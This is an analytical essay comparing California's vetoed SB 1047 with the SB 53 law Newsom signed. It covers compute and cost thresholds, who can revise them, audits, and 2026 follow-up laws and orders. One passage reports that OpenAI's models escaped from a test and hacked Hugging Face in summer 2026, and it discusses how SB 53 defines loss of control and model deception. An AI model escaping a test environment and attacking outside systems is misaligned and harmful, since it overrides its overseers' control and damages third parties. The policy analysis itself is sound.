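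Neither Wiener nor Calvin gave a timetable or much evidence in his statement. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, but the support he gave was that leading AI experts had helped write it. Krishnan argued that before regulating preemptively, lawmakers should have forecasts of what larger models will do that are as rigorous as climate science, and should also believe that developers are hiding dangerous capabilities or flaws. Anthropic had been more specific. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) quotes its warning that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". Anthropic had access to its own test results, but its forecast falls well short of Krishnan's standard.

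Kohler and Klaus also responded to critics who said that yearly audits would "prematurely calcify" the young field of AI safety, because auditors would hold companies to best practices that did not yet exist. They thought audits could instead help flexible standards develop. They also pointed out that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. Without SB 1047, each company would decide for itself what that meant, and a court would rule on whether it had been right only after somebody was hurt.

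Congress learned about the dangers of steamboats in much the same way. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that Congress passed the 1838 law after the Moselle's boilers exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and the stricter 1852 law thirty-three days after at least seventy people died on the Henry Clay. The first law's failure is a fair warning about legislating in a hurry, but by then Congress had plenty of evidence from accidents that had killed passengers.

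## Was SB 1047 harder to adapt than the law Newsom later signed?

Newsom complained that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and computing power. He did not mention that the bill required a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year. SB 53, the law he signed in 2025, gives no agency that power.

### What SB 1047 left open to revision

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the bill's two compute thresholds by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The initial thresholds were 10^26 operations for new models and a lower figure for fine-tuned ones. The updated thresholds would have had to reflect technical developments and the scientific literature, and identify models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm.

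For this check, the agency would have had to consider the computing power that had gone into covered models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. The first factor is slightly circular, since a dangerous model below the threshold is not a covered model, but the bill did not stop the agency from looking at smaller models too. If the agency missed the deadline, the old numbers would have stayed in force until it acted.

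The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change, which could have slowed updates. But the governor would have appointed most of its members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed them at will. A governor who thought the thresholds were out of date could have pressed the board to approve new ones.

The developers' duties were also fairly flexible. The bill required "reasonable care", which depends on what a careful company would do at the time. In judging a developer's care, a court could consider whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with comparably powerful models. As the better companies improved their practices, the others would have found it harder to defend their own, without any change to the statute. But a company cannot be sure in advance what such a standard requires. To reduce this uncertainty,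 the agency would have had to publish more specific guidance every year.

Under SB 1047, developers would have had to review their protocols yearly in light of new capabilities and industry best practices. They would also have had to consider current guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This second requirement was weak, since a company could have read the guidance and rejected it. Still, the bill already required developers to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised in the veto message.

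### What only the Legislature could have changed

The agency could not change the $100 million cost condition, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. Because a new model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost figure to be covered, the agency could not have extended the bill to cheaper models by lowering the compute threshold.

An example with assumed numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time needed for a training run at the threshold is then

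10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

If a chip-hour costs $2, training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, and the bill covers the model. At $1 an hour, training costs $69 million and the bill does not cover the same model, though it is just as capable and dangerous. The cutoff is $1.44 an hour.

A run half that size, at the original price of $2, also costs $69 million, so the agency could not have covered the model by lowering the compute threshold. At that price, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and lowering the threshold below that number would have made no difference.

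Real chips and prices vary, but as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the bill would gradually have stopped covering models of a given size. The agency could have narrowed the law further by raising the compute threshold, but lowering the threshold would not have brought in models that failed the cost condition.

This supports Newsom's complaint about smaller models, because an agency that discovered a dangerous one would probably have had to ask the Legislature to act. The agency also had no authority to add a test of how people use a model, so it could not have addressed his complaint about deployment. If "adaptability" meant fitting the rules to the setting, regulation could not have made SB 1047 adaptable.

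### From the expert report to SB 53

The experts Newsom recruited after the veto published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It advised lawmakers to design thresholds so that the numbers could be updated and, if necessary, the measure itself replaced. This went further than SB 1047, which let the agency change the number of operations but not replace operations with another measure.

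Senator Scott Wiener used the report to rewrite SB 53, a bill he already had before the Legislature. In July, he amended it to add transparency requirements for the largest AI companies, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In an analysis from the middle of that year, California Assembly staff quoted Newsom's demand for a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself" and described SB 53 as a narrower, "light-touch" successor to SB 1047.

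SB 53 originally allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a developer subject to the law by regulation, without new legislation. Legislators removed that power before the final vote and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. A later analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

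There is a reasonable argument for letting legislators decide which companies a law covers. The choice is political, and a company planning a large training run would like to know that an official cannot change the answer the following year. But this argument supports predictability, which is often at odds with adaptability, and in this case the bill's critics got more predictability than adaptability.

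Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. In ZwillGen's comparison, the law firm lists several requirements of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including the ability to shut a model down and penalties based on computing costs. The main differences are these:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some fine-tuned versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at any cost; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
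| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; adopt a safety protocol; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish information about new models and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Audits | Yearly independent audits from 2026 | None |
| Who may change the compute threshold | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

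### How SB 53 can change

Only another statute or a ballot measure can change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature "whether and how to update" them, but nothing in it allows the department or any other agency to make the changes. The Office of Emergency Services can make some regulations under the act, but these concern which federal reporting rules a company may follow in place of California's. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is therefore generous in calling SB 53 "designed to evolve".

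The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the date by which SB 1047 would have required new thresholds in a binding regulation. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited public comments until June 1, 2026. If legislators act on the recommendations by passing an ordinary bill in autumn 2027, the new definitions will probably apply from January 2028, a year later than under SB 1047.

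The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These sensible criteria favor counting operations, because a company can plan its computing budget in advance but cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do. They may discourage the department from recommending a different measure, which Newsom's experts thought might become necessary.

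SB 53 is more flexible about what companies must do. A large developer writes its own framework explaining how it determines whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. It must review the framework every year, and may change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can make these changes without legislators, but it can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it. SB 1047 would also have let developers rewrite their protocols, but its duty of reasonable care, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would have limited how weak a protocol could become.

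The best defense of this approach is in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the experts Newsom named on the day of the veto. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that acts too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose information that lawmakers can use to write better rules. This is a reasonable idea of adaptability and fairly close to what Newsom asked for in 2024, but it works only if the Legislature acts on what it learns. SB 1047 would also have required developers to disclose information, and it would have given an agency limited power to respond.

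SB 53 clearly handles changes in computing prices better than SB 1047 because it has no $100 million condition. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered whether a chip-hour costs $2 or $1. The half-sized run in the example would still not be covered.

SB 53 does little to answer Newsom's other objections to SB 1047. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, and its coverage does not depend on how a model is used, though developers must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Its lighter duties arguably answer the complaint about burdening basic functions, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has less to do. They do not answer the complaint about a "false sense of security", since a law with lighter duties can miss a dangerous model just as easily. Legislators conceded this in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller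 companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Frontier models below the threshold

Some frontier models already fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He did not give a figure for each model, but his disclosure is much better evidence than outsiders' estimates, which he said had usually been too high.

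How much this matters for SB 53 depends on what counts as training. The law adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions) and other material changes. Kaplan's figure apparently includes that later work. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification to that effect by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. If the figure had left the later work out, many of the models might have crossed the legal threshold. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, most of its 2026 models are not legally "frontier models", even though some were at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

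Anthropic itself probably remains subject to the law. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and the definition has no expiry date, so training one such model is enough to keep a company covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most".

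But even when the law covers a company, most of its duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold or apply its framework to it, and the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. The whistleblower rules are an exception because they cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose "foundation model" of a frontier developer. An employee responsible for safety could therefore report a serious danger from a smaller model and still be protected. Even these rules would not cover a new company that reached the frontier without ever training a model above 10^26 operations.

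SB 1047 would have missed the same models at first. The agency could then have lowered the compute threshold, but because of the cost condition, this would have added only models trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, on the assumptions used earlier and with chip-hours at $2. Kaplan wrote that in many cases Anthropic's models had used "considerably less" than 10^26, and the agency probably couldn't have covered many of those. So Newsom was right about SB 1047 on this point, but he then signed a law with the same gap. He had also warned about "smaller, specialized" models, while these come from one of the largest AI companies.

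In 2025, Orrick's lawyers expected the opposite problem. They thought cheaper computing and heavy investment would push more models over the threshold and bring in developers the law was not meant for. Both problems can occur at once, because as companies find more efficient training methods, a frontier model may need fewer than 10^26 operations while a company well behind the frontier may use more. Raising or lowering the number cannot fix both errors, which is a good reason to be able to replace the measure.

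The companies are considering an alternative for their own use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thought loss had drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they can do in science and coding. It would also do poorly on one of the criteria the Department of Technology must apply, because a developer can only forecast a model's loss before training it.

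### Incidents, audits and executive orders

A different definition became a problem in summer 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, which Wiener called a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

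The wording of SB 53 helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the hack would have met that test, but the test did not require an injury. The Department of Technology must review three of SB 53's definitions each year, and the definition of an incident is not among them.

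The state used both executive orders and statutes in 2026. On March 30, Newsom issued an order on the government's own purchase and use of AI, directing his administration to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The order placed no safety duties on AI developers in general. In September he signed two statutes on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

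De Boer pointed out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that neither statute requires an audit of any particular model. The registry does not have to be fully operating until January 1, 2029, three years after SB 1047's yearly audits would have begun. The delay addresses the worry that SB 1047's audits were premature, because California is now building the auditing profession first. But legislators would have to pass another law to require audits of frontier models.

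In September, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) revived the idea of a kill switch and directed agencies to speed up work on both statutes. He also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Two months later, his administration proposed that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposed giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

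In the 2026 press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Newsom promised to move "as quickly as technology evolves". The Government Operations Agency, which prepared the recommendations, would by then have been finishing its first regulations on compute thresholds and audits if he had signed SB 1047.
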